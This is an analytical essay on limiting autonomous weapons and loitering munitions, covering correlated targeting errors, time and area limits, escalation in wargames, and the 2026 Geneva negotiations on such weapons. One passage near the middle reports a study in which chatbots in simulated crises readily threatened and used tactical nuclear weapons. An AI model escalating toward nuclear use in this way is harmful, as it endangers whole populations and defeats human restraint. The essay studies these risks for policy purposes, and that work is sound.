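A small error rate can also produce many errors if a weapon has enough opportunities. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter. In Iraq, where 60 Patriot batteries were deployed and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, a Pentagon advisory board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. Over that many encounters, such weapons would attack friendly aircraft hundreds of times.

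### When the munitions make the same mistake

If an average of 33 in 100 strikes are wrong, a mission of 100 strikes might always have about 33 wrong ones, or most missions might have none and some might have 100. The second pattern can occur when munitions make the same mistake together instead of erring independently. Scharre argues that human errors are varied enough to be fairly independent. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, but copies of one program easily can. He therefore wants armies to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do.

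Here are three ways to get the same average with a two-hour limit and λ at 0.2.

| How the errors occur | Average wrong strikes | Typical mission | Chance of 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33 | 24 to 42 | Practically zero |
| A shared flaw affects one mission in ten | 33 | About 26, but 100 when the flaw appears | 10% |
| All munitions always make the same choice | 33 | Either 0 or 100 | 33% |

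The middle row might describe software that performs well except in low winter sun, a condition its developers never tested. An army could fly several missions without discovering the flaw, and its record would look slightly better than the true average until it lost control of all 100.

Jacques showed how such a link can arise even without a flaw in the code. He imagined three kinds of harmless object, which the software attacks 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, mixed so that the average is 10%. If one munition has attacked an object, that object is more likely to be the kind attacked 20% of the time, so the chance that a second munition will also attack it is 14.5%, compared with 9.5% if the first left it alone.

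This weakens a safeguard that Jacques tested, in which a second munition has to confirm a target before either attacks. If errors were independent, confirmation would cut the chance of a false attack on each object in the illustration from 2% to 0.04%. In his simulations, it raised the chance of destroying the target from 14% to 38% where false targets were common and warheads were weak. Where false targets were rare and warheads strong, it slightly reduced success because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. But a decoy built to fool that particular software would usually fool the second munition too, and in Jacques's scheme both would then attack it.

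Research on other kinds of software suggests that errors can be very strongly linked across systems that run the same software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, according to which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a test in which ten copies of a language model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The copies tended to be all right or all wrong, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

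That figure comes from a standard formula. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then N copies are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. The measured correlation was about 0.68, which gives 10 ÷ 7.1 = 1.4. With the same correlation, 100 munitions would be worth about 1.5. Munitions probably do better than this, because the forecasters all answered the same questions, while munitions in different valleys look at different objects. But even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 100 munitions to the equivalent of about nine.

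Buying software from several companies should help, though perhaps less than an army would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company, and concluded that using several is "not a panacea". Part of the reason may be that some cases are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expected on hard questions. Whatever the reason, if two companies' software mistakes a dusty harvester at dusk for a target, the harvester will be hit.

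There is also a case for shared software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using a single algorithm in hiring, lending or criminal justice is less harmful than critics suppose. An army could add that one program is easier to test thoroughly than five, and that a single update can correct it everywhere. Shared software may well lower the average number of wrong strikes. But 100 wrong strikes in one afternoon are probably worse than 100 spread over three missions, because hospitals and the people trying to send an abort have to deal with them all at once.

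Because the mistakes are correlated, the first ones are a warning about the rest. If the army released ten munitions, checked what they hit and only then released more, a shared flaw would cause ten wrong strikes instead of 100. In the middle row of the table, this would reduce the average from 33 to about 24. However, armies often launch many weapons together to overwhelm air defences, and weapons sent ten at a time are easier to defend against.

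### Where the model fails

In the model, the munition is always searching new ground, but many loitering munitions circle over the same place. A holding area of 10 square kilometres would contain two confusing objects on average, and the munition would scan all of it in 12 minutes. If its software correctly rejected both objects on the first circuit and nothing changed, it would probably reject them on every later circuit too. The chance of a wrong strike would then stay near 4% however long the munition flew, instead of reaching 33% after two hours. But vehicles come and go and the light changes, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

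A small search area can therefore prevent more damage than a short time limit, and may reduce effectiveness only slightly if the army knows roughly where its target is. In one scenario that Kish and colleagues studied, the target was near a known point, but the munition searched outwards to ten times the typical error in that position. About 99% of the chance of finding the target lay in the inner 9% of the area. Searching the rest added almost nothing except false targets. When they capped the chance of a false attack at 20% and kept the threshold fixed over the whole area, the chance of hitting the target fell from 61.5% to 5.7%. Results were much better when the munition could switch off its sensor before flying too far out.

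In the model, objects are also spread at random and λ is constant. Real lorries gather on roads and in villages, so a munition may pass nothing for an hour and then 50 objects in a minute. Schulz, like most of this literature, assumed that nothing on the ground moves. If refugees start to arrive after launch, λ grows during the flight, and the simple model understates the value of a short limit. Suppose λ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 every hour. The chance of a wrong strike within two hours is then 55% instead of 33%, but within half an hour it is still only 12%.

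Assuming that no real targets are present exaggerates the danger when there are some, since a munition that hits a tank can't go on to hit a tractor. If a munition would find and attack a real target about once an hour, the chance of a wrong strike within two hours falls from 33% to 15%. The assumption fits a munition sent to the wrong valley, or one that arrives after the enemy has left.

Another simplifying assumption is that every limit works. Self-destruct timers sometimes fail, and a software limit on search time might have the same flaw as the targeting software.

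The decoy calculation has a different weakness, because it treats provocation as a higher rate of accidents. Someone with a single transmitter can't provoke 100 strikes if the first munition destroys it, so the number of decoys may limit the damage before the number of munitions does. However, a transmitter could survive and attract more munitions if its false signal draws them to a place some distance away.

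But the militia with a transmitter on the customs post needs only one strike, at a place and time it has chosen. Caps of ten and 100 munitions both allow that strike, and the model doesn't include its political effect.

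## Does limiting the damage also limit escalation?

Limits on a weapon probably do more to reduce the scale of retaliation for a mistaken strike than to prevent retaliation. In wargames, military officers respond very differently depending on whether an attack has killed anyone, so the first few deaths may affect their response more than the next fifty. The main experiments don't test time limits or aborts directly, so much of the argument extrapolates from their results.

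### Less to avenge

A less damaging attack should give the victim less reason to retaliate. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) separates two motives for retaliation. One is to prevent the next attack, usually by doing the attacker about as much harm as it did. The other is anger, which makes people want revenge and accept greater risks to get it.

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents also differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg ran a set of wargames that varied only the type of aircraft.

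Twenty-eight people with military experience played in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were just more aggressive, random assignment would put all three in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

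The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one of them concluded. They still wanted to discourage further attacks and chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

These players were responding to the loss of a drone, not to an attack by one. If victims of a wrong strike reason the same way, destroying an unattended radar might lead only to a protest, while killing four people might lead to air strikes. Cutting the number of wrong strikes from 100 to ten would save many lives, but the remaining strikes could still kill more than enough people to provoke retaliation.

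Limiting the damage might still make the retaliation smaller. The teams that chose force tried to keep it proportionate. One officer wanted to destroy a whole company of Katunian missile sites, but the team settled on one site. Lin-Greenberg didn't vary the number of deaths, though, so we don't know how much smaller the response would be if fewer people died.

### Stopping a "flash war"

Limits might also stop an exchange between autonomous weapons before it escalates. Scharre calls this danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. The journalist Joshua Keating recounts the comparison in Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The index recovered in less than an hour, but some of the damage from a flash war, such as the sinking of a ship, would be permanent.

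Suppose that two armies have autonomous munitions that answer every strike with two of their own, and that each round takes a minute. Ten rounds would produce 1,023 strikes. If each army had released only ten munitions, the exchange would end in the fifth round, after 20 strikes. A two-hour time limit would not prevent any of the 1,023 strikes, because they would all happen within ten minutes.

The cap ends only the automatic part of the fighting. Officers on both sides can still launch more munitions, but they now have a chance to decide whether to do so. That matters because, as Burgess Laird argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), leaders may lose control of a crisis when weapons act faster than politicians can exchange messages and look for a way out.

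Laird also gives a reason to doubt that a lull will calm the conflict. Autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat a reduction in enemy operations as an opening rather than as restraint. If side A's munitions reach their time limit and ditch, side B's may detect a gap and advance into it. Nobody can impose a halt on both armies, as a stock exchange can on all its traders, so a limit that only one side observes may reward the other for continuing.

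### How an abort looks from the ground

A visible abort might persuade people on the ground that nobody meant to attack. If a munition dives towards a customs post, then pulls up and flies away, the officials there have some reason to think that an operator noticed a mistake. Giving up the strike is also better evidence of good intentions than a statement from a ministry.

But the officials could interpret it as a threat. One of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams chose a show of force instead of destroying the missile site because it would "signal that we can." A munition that dives and pulls away looks much like a show of force. The officials might also think it had malfunctioned, or that their own side had jammed it.

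An abort that comes after the first few strikes is even harder to explain. If an operator could call off the fourth munition, the victims will ask why nobody called off the first three. The operator may have needed ten minutes to recognise the mistake, but the victims' government may not believe that. An abort function therefore makes it harder to claim that the munitions struck without human control.

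The signal of restraint may reach a machine rather than a person. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those of de-escalation. An automated air-defence system may register a munition that pulls out of its dive only as an aircraft still within range.

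### One strike on the right object

Someone who wants a war chooses a target for its political meaning, so the amount of damage hardly matters. Johnson argues that, for a third party, provoking two nuclear powers is becoming a more accessible and plausible alternative to acquiring its own nuclear weapon. A militia needs far less money and expertise to use a transmitter than to build a nuclear bomb.

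Limits on a weapon cannot prevent provocations in which nothing is fired. Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute includes an example from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

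The exchange went no further than words, however, and Johnson acknowledges that many people have considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable. The plan depends on the victim blaming the wrong country and acting before it discovers the mistake, so a limit can help even against a deliberate provocation. If the militia's strike on the customs post is the only one, B has a reason to investigate before acting, whereas ten strikes on ten border posts would look like the start of an invasion.

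In 1999 the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. This single strike on a very sensitive target caused a diplomatic crisis but not a war. Keating points out that relations were comparatively friendly then and China's military was much smaller, and thinks a similar strike today might start a war.

B can't see the timer, which also affects whether it waits. Suppose a munition hits the customs post 15 minutes into a two-hour limit, while others are still overhead. A knows the rest will be down within an hour and three-quarters, but B knows only that more strikes may be coming. Laird argues that a government facing such weapons may strike first because it fears its own forces won't survive a sudden attack.

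Lin-Greenberg's teams took half an hour to recommend retaliation, which was all the time the rules allowed. On that timetable, B could order an attack 75 minutes before A's last munition ran out of fuel. A shorter loiter-time limit would help only if B learned about it in time, or if the munitions came down before B decided.

B can't see A's intentions either. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, argues that international stability depends partly on telling accidental from intentional escalation, and that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence. B knows that A would call the strike an accident whether or not it was one.

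### Small losses in RAND's wargame

The RAND report describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and policy organisation, published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

After some early manoeuvres, China's AI ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft.

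Although nobody had died yet, Japan and the United States now decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed submarine. China fired missiles at their fleets, causing damage and casualties, and declared victory when the ships withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

The early losses were small and bloodless, yet they led to a battle between fleets. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes this partly to players finding it psychologically easy to attack something with nobody on board. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones. Keeping each incident small may therefore delay escalation without preventing it.

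According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But in the published account, people made most of the decisions on the American and Japanese side, so the first lethal step looks deliberate, and a timer on a weapon would not have changed their minds.

RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to the results. But the more cautious side in RAND's wargame lost the initiative, which might discourage a real army from copying it. This was one game with one group of players, so it illustrates how a crisis could grow but not how often that would happen.

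### Experiments with weapons that malfunction

More recent games include an accident caused by an AI-enabled weapon. In autumn 2025, Keating took part in one that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in Washington. Political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders during a confrontation over Taiwan. They had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests and would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region.

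Keating's team switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned, opened fire on an American ship and killed some of the people on board. American politicians demanded retaliation, the US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan's, and the United States came close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan. The American reaction was scripted, so the game shows how people manage a weapon that has caused an accident, but not how the country it hit would respond.

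*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a similar game in which experts played the American side. Each team set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon and then learned that it had not performed as intended. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the training of its crew, and whether China was trying to escalate the crisis or keep things as they were. Here too, the players represented the country that owned the weapon.

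Lin-Greenberg's method would suit a direct test of whether limits reduce escalation. Every team could learn that a foreign munition had killed four of its soldiers. Half the teams could then see the remaining munitions turn away, while the other half saw them keep circling. Another version could vary the number of deaths. If the teams that saw the munitions turn away were less willing to retaliate, that would be much better evidence than any available now.

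Such games are small because officers have little free time. Chatbots would be cheaper players, but they seem to be poor substitutes. Keating reports a February 2026 study from King's College London in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Other researchers have found that suitable prompts make the models less aggressive, so the result may depend on the prompt.

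### Would commanders use safer weapons more often?

One objection to limits is that they may make commanders more willing to release autonomous weapons. Each release would do less harm, but there would be more releases. Total harm could still fall while the risk of war rose, because every wrong strike gives someone a reason to retaliate.

Suppose an army makes ten mistaken releases during a long crisis, each causing ten wrong strikes and carrying a 2% chance of starting a war. It then caps each release at one strike. The table shows what happens if commanders behave as before and if they release weapons twice as often. The last two columns differ in whether they assume that a one-strike mistake is as likely to start a war as a ten-strike mistake.

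| | Mistaken releases | Wrong strikes | Chance of war if size makes no difference | Chance of war if the cap halves the risk per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 100 | 18% | 18% |
| Cap, same use | 10 | 10 | 18% | 10% |
| Cap, double use | 20 | 20 | 33% | 18% |

In the bottom row, the cap prevents 80 wrong strikes, but it doesn't reduce the chance of war and may nearly double it. The outcome depends on how much the size of a mistake affects the response, which Lin-Greenberg's games didn't measure.

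There is some evidence that countries are more willing to fight when their weapons keep their own soldiers out of danger. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons lowers the political cost of attacking, making low-intensity conflicts between equals more likely. They warn that these conflicts could grow into larger wars. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of Lin-Greenberg's talk about his book of that name, describes a similar trade-off, with more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. In another wargame run by Lin-Greenberg, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation.

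RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses a mathematical model of a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation also reports a test in which robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention.

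These studies concern the danger to a country's own forces and the cost of fighting. A commander who releases a drone because it has no pilot may not be influenced by a reliable half-hour timer. The Hoover game is more relevant to this question. Keating's team switched on an untested system with a safeguard it considered cautious, and the system still fired on an American ship. We can't tell whether the team would have left the system off without the safeguard. But every group in the game kept the requirement for a human order throughout the crisis, despite assurances that the system was reliable, so confidence in the system did not lead them to give it more freedom.

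The objection that limits make commanders readier to use a weapon applies only if fear of mistakes was holding them back, and armies in serious danger use risky weapons anyway. In Ukraine, jamming led both sides to adopt drones that nobody can stop once the link is lost. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that the more confident a country is that it could strike back after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI.

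An army can limit the number of releases in a crisis as well as what each munition may do. Commanders then can't compensate for the restrictions on each munition by releasing weapons more often. If they ask for a higher limit on releases, a senior officer or a minister has to decide whether the risk is worth it.

### Telling an opponent about the limits

Disclosing a limit can help an opponent wait out the weapon, though how much depends on the weapon. Someone who knows that a minefield will destroy itself after four hours can wait and cross it afterward. The possible self-destruct times of American scatterable mines are already public, but an enemy doesn't know which one the crew has chosen. Keeping that choice secret preserves most of the mines' military value.

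A radar crew that knows a Harpy can search for 2.5 hours can keep its radar off for three hours. But the crew can't use the radar against aircraft during that time, which may be all the attacker wanted. The launch time is more useful to the militia at the customs post than the endurance, so an army can publish the endurance and keep the launch time secret.

Disclosing an abort function might also weaken a threat. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, imagined in a 2019 paper that President Kennedy had autonomous weapons during the Cuban Missile Crisis. As Keating recounts, Kennedy could have programmed them to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to break the blockade. If the Soviet leaders had believed that the weapons would not wait for his orders, they might have been more likely to turn the ships back, just as a driver in a game of chicken is more likely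 to swerve after the other driver throws away the steering wheel. If Kennedy had announced that the weapons had an abort function, the Soviet leaders would have known that he could still call off the attack.

The threat may have little effect, however. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched. Horowitz also warned that a leader would be trusting a machine that might make mistakes or misinterpret an ambiguous incident.

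Some limits are easier to believe than others. B can estimate from wreckage how much fuel a munition carries or how long its battery lasts. It can't check a software timer, which A could change just before launch. A small battery is therefore more reassuring to B than a promised software timer, although both may prevent the same number of wrong strikes.

Disclosing such limits may also affect how strong a country looks. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, AI could change how states perceive the balance of power, which could trigger inadvertent escalation. If one country announced strict limits on weapons that a rival had feared, the rival might feel safer, or it might decide that the country was now weak enough to attack.

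In *AI and international stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) propose confidence-building measures, including standards for sharing information about AI-enabled systems and notifying other countries about them. They argue that even rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. They describe these measures as "not a panacea", and a country that does want a war has no reason to observe them.

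Existing agreements are a poor starting point. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both the United States and China had large unmanned forces. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, found that some current rules for ships and aircraft require precautions an unmanned vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock, and that others cover only craft with crews.

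A message sent after a wrong strike might reassure an opponent more than general information shared in peacetime. If one of A's ten munitions hit the customs post, A could tell B that the other nine would ditch in a particular empty valley at 2:40 p.m., and B could watch them do it. That would give B evidence that A controlled its weapons and wanted to stop. A would give away very little, since it would no longer want those munitions to attack.

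The two countries would need a channel that works within minutes, whereas India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022. B would also have to hold its fire until 2:40, which could be disastrous if A were lying to gain time. B would have more reason to wait if the two armies had practised sending such messages and the munitions had come down when A said they would.

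## What limits do states now accept for autonomous weapons?

Most states accept that autonomous weapons need limits on where, for how long and against what they may act. They have agreed on specific figures only in the older rules on mines and submunitions. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW approved a text that lists such limits in general terms, but in November they failed to agree to make it a treaty.

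### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the US military's autonomous weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that their commander and operator intended. If a weapon cannot do so, it must stop or request further input from the operator. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012.

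If a commander sends a munition to search a valley for two hours, it must then stop searching or request more time. If jamming has cut the link, it can only stop. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so it doesn't prevent a commander from giving overly broad orders. A six-hour search of three valleys would also comply if the commander intended it.

The Pentagon has been preparing an update, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The article argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The definitions determine which weapons have to meet the requirements.

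### "Should" and "and/or"

In Geneva, a group of government experts has spent three years drafting limits on lethal autonomous weapon systems that all CCW parties might accept. These systems can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

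The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, went further, saying that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also ensure that it can be deactivated "in a timely manner", that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism, or both.

The word "should" makes this a recommendation. The drafters used "must", "shall" and "it is prohibited" elsewhere in the document, so the choice was deliberate. A state that released munitions with no time limit would not break this paragraph, but it might break another, which prohibits using LAWS if their effects can't be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law (the law that governs fighting in war) requires. If a munition could lawfully be used over a town only with a short time limit, the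 limit would in effect be compulsory there, but the state that launches the munition judges whether that is the case.

The words "and/or" allow a munition to have a remote off-switch, an automatic mechanism, or both. If the off-switch is the only safeguard, nothing shuts the munition down after it loses its link. Without an off-switch, nobody can intervene before the automatic mechanism acts. A battery that runs flat after several hours might count as that mechanism, provided the warhead can't fire without it. Scattered anti-personnel mines, by contrast, must have two automatic mechanisms.

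"Timely" is just as open to interpretation. A command that takes effect after 15 seconds is usually too late for a munition in its final dive, but 15 minutes may be soon enough for one that is still crossing empty country.

### What changed in 2026

The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text several times before the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. The next table compares the December version with the drafts delegates discussed there. Much of the second column comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript.

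| Subject | December 2025 | Drafts in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the operation | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits on target types, duration and area |
| Changes during the mission | The system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | A person must make or authorise any material change |
| Switching off | Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism | Timely deactivation or neutralization |
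| Permitted targets | Military objects only, inside a defined perimeter | No restriction to objects that are military by nature |
| Weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | Paragraph deleted on 3 September |

The restriction on targets had been dropped by July. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argued that a tank or a radar is unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike, unlike a bus that has carried soldiers.

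The chair removed the cap on engagements from the proposals at the start of the last week. Denmark welcomed this, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the cap restored. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered the cap, but argued that making a weapon seek fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements is a very practical way to keep its actions in line with the commander's intent.

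Norway's argument is strongest for drones that carry several missiles, since a single-use munition can engage only once whatever the text says. The cap on engagements probably didn't return. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair described what was apparently this clause as essentially in line with the 2023 report, which didn't mention a number of engagements.

The chair deleted the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons after delegations could not settle on a verb. Some rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Chile and others regretted the deletion.

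Belgium wanted the text to specify that only a person operating the system may authorise changes to the mission. If the text says only "a human", the weapon could in principle send its request to an employee of the manufacturer, who could approve it. This affects every other limit, because somebody far from the operation could, for example, extend a two-hour search.

### Which weapons the text covers

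On the last day, the chair put on record that the group understood its description of LAWS to depend on what a system can do, not what its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. A quadcopter with both a manual and an autonomous mode would therefore count.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that attacks only such a group appears to fall outside the description, but one that a commander sends to find "armoured vehicles", and that itself selects which ones to hit, falls within it.

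On this reading, the text probably doesn't cover most of the drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after losing contact, because a pilot has already locked them onto one target. The off-switch and time limits wouldn't apply to these drones, even though their operators are the ones who most often lose the ability to abort.

### Is every limit compulsory?

The longest argument of the final week was about whether a state must apply all the limits or may pick the ones it finds useful. The ICRC said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It pointed out that the draft was already undemanding. The draft set no maximum area or time, and two of its clauses required only that users be able to limit or deactivate the weapon, not that they do so. The ICRC said that if states could also treat these measures as optional, the measures would become meaningless.

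Canada replied that the measures depend on context, are not existing obligations and need not all be applied together. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel called them practical tools and wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". China found the references to scale, duration and area "quite limiting" and preferred to keep only the reference to types of targets. It wanted to require deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed".

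The United States took a position in between. It considers three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It thought "can" was too weak for the last of these, because merely being able to limit the effects doesn't satisfy the law. But it does not consider it always feasible to switch a weapon off or intervene while it operates.

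For deactivation, the United States wanted to replace "in a timely manner" with wording based on the 1996 rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines, the one rule for scattered mines that sets no numerical time limits. Under the American wording, a state would neutralise or deactivate a weapon "to the extent feasible" once it no longer served its military purpose. American diplomats argued that the law of war doesn't set abstract time limits on weapons.

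Bangladesh and Pakistan supported the ICRC's position. Pakistan didn't want a "menu" from which states could choose, but was willing to leave the question open if the group couldn't agree to make the measures mandatory. Norway thought the chair's wording left the question open by describing the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, and called the solution "quite clever".

Making time limits compulsory may matter less in practice than the argument suggests if the limits can be any length. A navy could give a ship's missile-defence gun a limit of one month and renew it, and an army that wants a munition to loiter over a city for nine hours could set a nine-hour limit. But manufacturers would have to build in a way to set the limit, and an officer would have to choose and record a value and could later have to defend it.

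### Control while the weapon is operating

Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy, citing an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

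Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which an attack can't be aborted. This is true of a loitering munition in its dive. But Finland also said that an autonomous weapon's own software could call off an attack at any point. Such software needs no radio link and reacts faster than a person. But it may be the same software that misidentified a harvester as a tank, in which case the error would not trigger an abort.

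Norway read the Irish proposal less strictly, as meaning that whenever the law requires a new judgement, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon. Norway had in mind the duty of constant care for civilians in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires an attacker to reassess when circumstances change. A judgement made before launch may be enough for a weapon that strikes within a minute, but not for one that circles for hours.

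Pakistan distinguished between requiring people to act with care and requiring them to have the capacity to stop the weapon. A commander who plans diligently would meet the first requirement even if the weapon had no receiver and nobody could have stopped it, but meeting the second would take a receiver.

The United States tried to meet Ireland's concern with a separate measure under which states would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible". The effect of that phrase depends heavily on when feasibility is judged. During an attack, it is never feasible to abort a drone that was built without an antenna, even though fitting one at the design stage is usually feasible.

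### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026) lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair described the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. The report requires "control and human judgment", explains how people exercise it, and sets out the relevant measures. The December text had used the opposite order, "human judgement and control". Israel had wanted the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon, but Norway feared that the new one would weaken the human role.

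The report is not binding. Just before its adoption, Türkiye put on record that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" reflects only duties a state already has. It named six paragraphs that use "must", but the list was incomplete and did not include the paragraph containing the limits, by then number 36. Denmark, which supported the draft, also noted that it was not treaty text, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September.

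Supporters of strong rules accepted the report mainly as a starting point. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and said it would need to be "debugged". Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Still, states that disagree on most other questions in this field have now approved a common list of subjects that includes duration and area, so the next negotiators won't have to reargue whether those two belong.

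### The November conference

The CCW's Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to finish negotiations within a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, an all-night session broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November because Russia objected.

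In September, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Under the CCW's consensus rule, its opposition was enough to prevent a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The conference instead asked the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. To elaborate an instrument is to draft one, which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to good practice. The work will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

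That recommendation is likely to meet the same obstacle, since a state that opposes a treaty can block consensus on one. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as the governments behind the Mine Ban Treaty did. They would get stronger rules sooner, but probably without Russia, which has said that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive.

### Should the limits have figures?

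The rules for scattered anti-personnel mines allow up to 10% to remain after 30 days and at most one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The Geneva drafts set no comparable limits. An army that allows its munitions 20 minutes and one that allows nine hours could both truthfully say that they limit the duration of their attacks. In the earlier model of rare, accidental mistakes, a munition has about a 6% chance of hitting a wrong target in 20 minutes and about an 83% chance in nine hours.

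With a numerical limit, engineers would know what to build, buyers could put the requirement in a contract, and other governments could say that a particular weapon exceeds the limit instead of arguing about whether its limits are "adequate". A number would also keep "limited duration" from coming to mean longer periods as batteries and engines improve.

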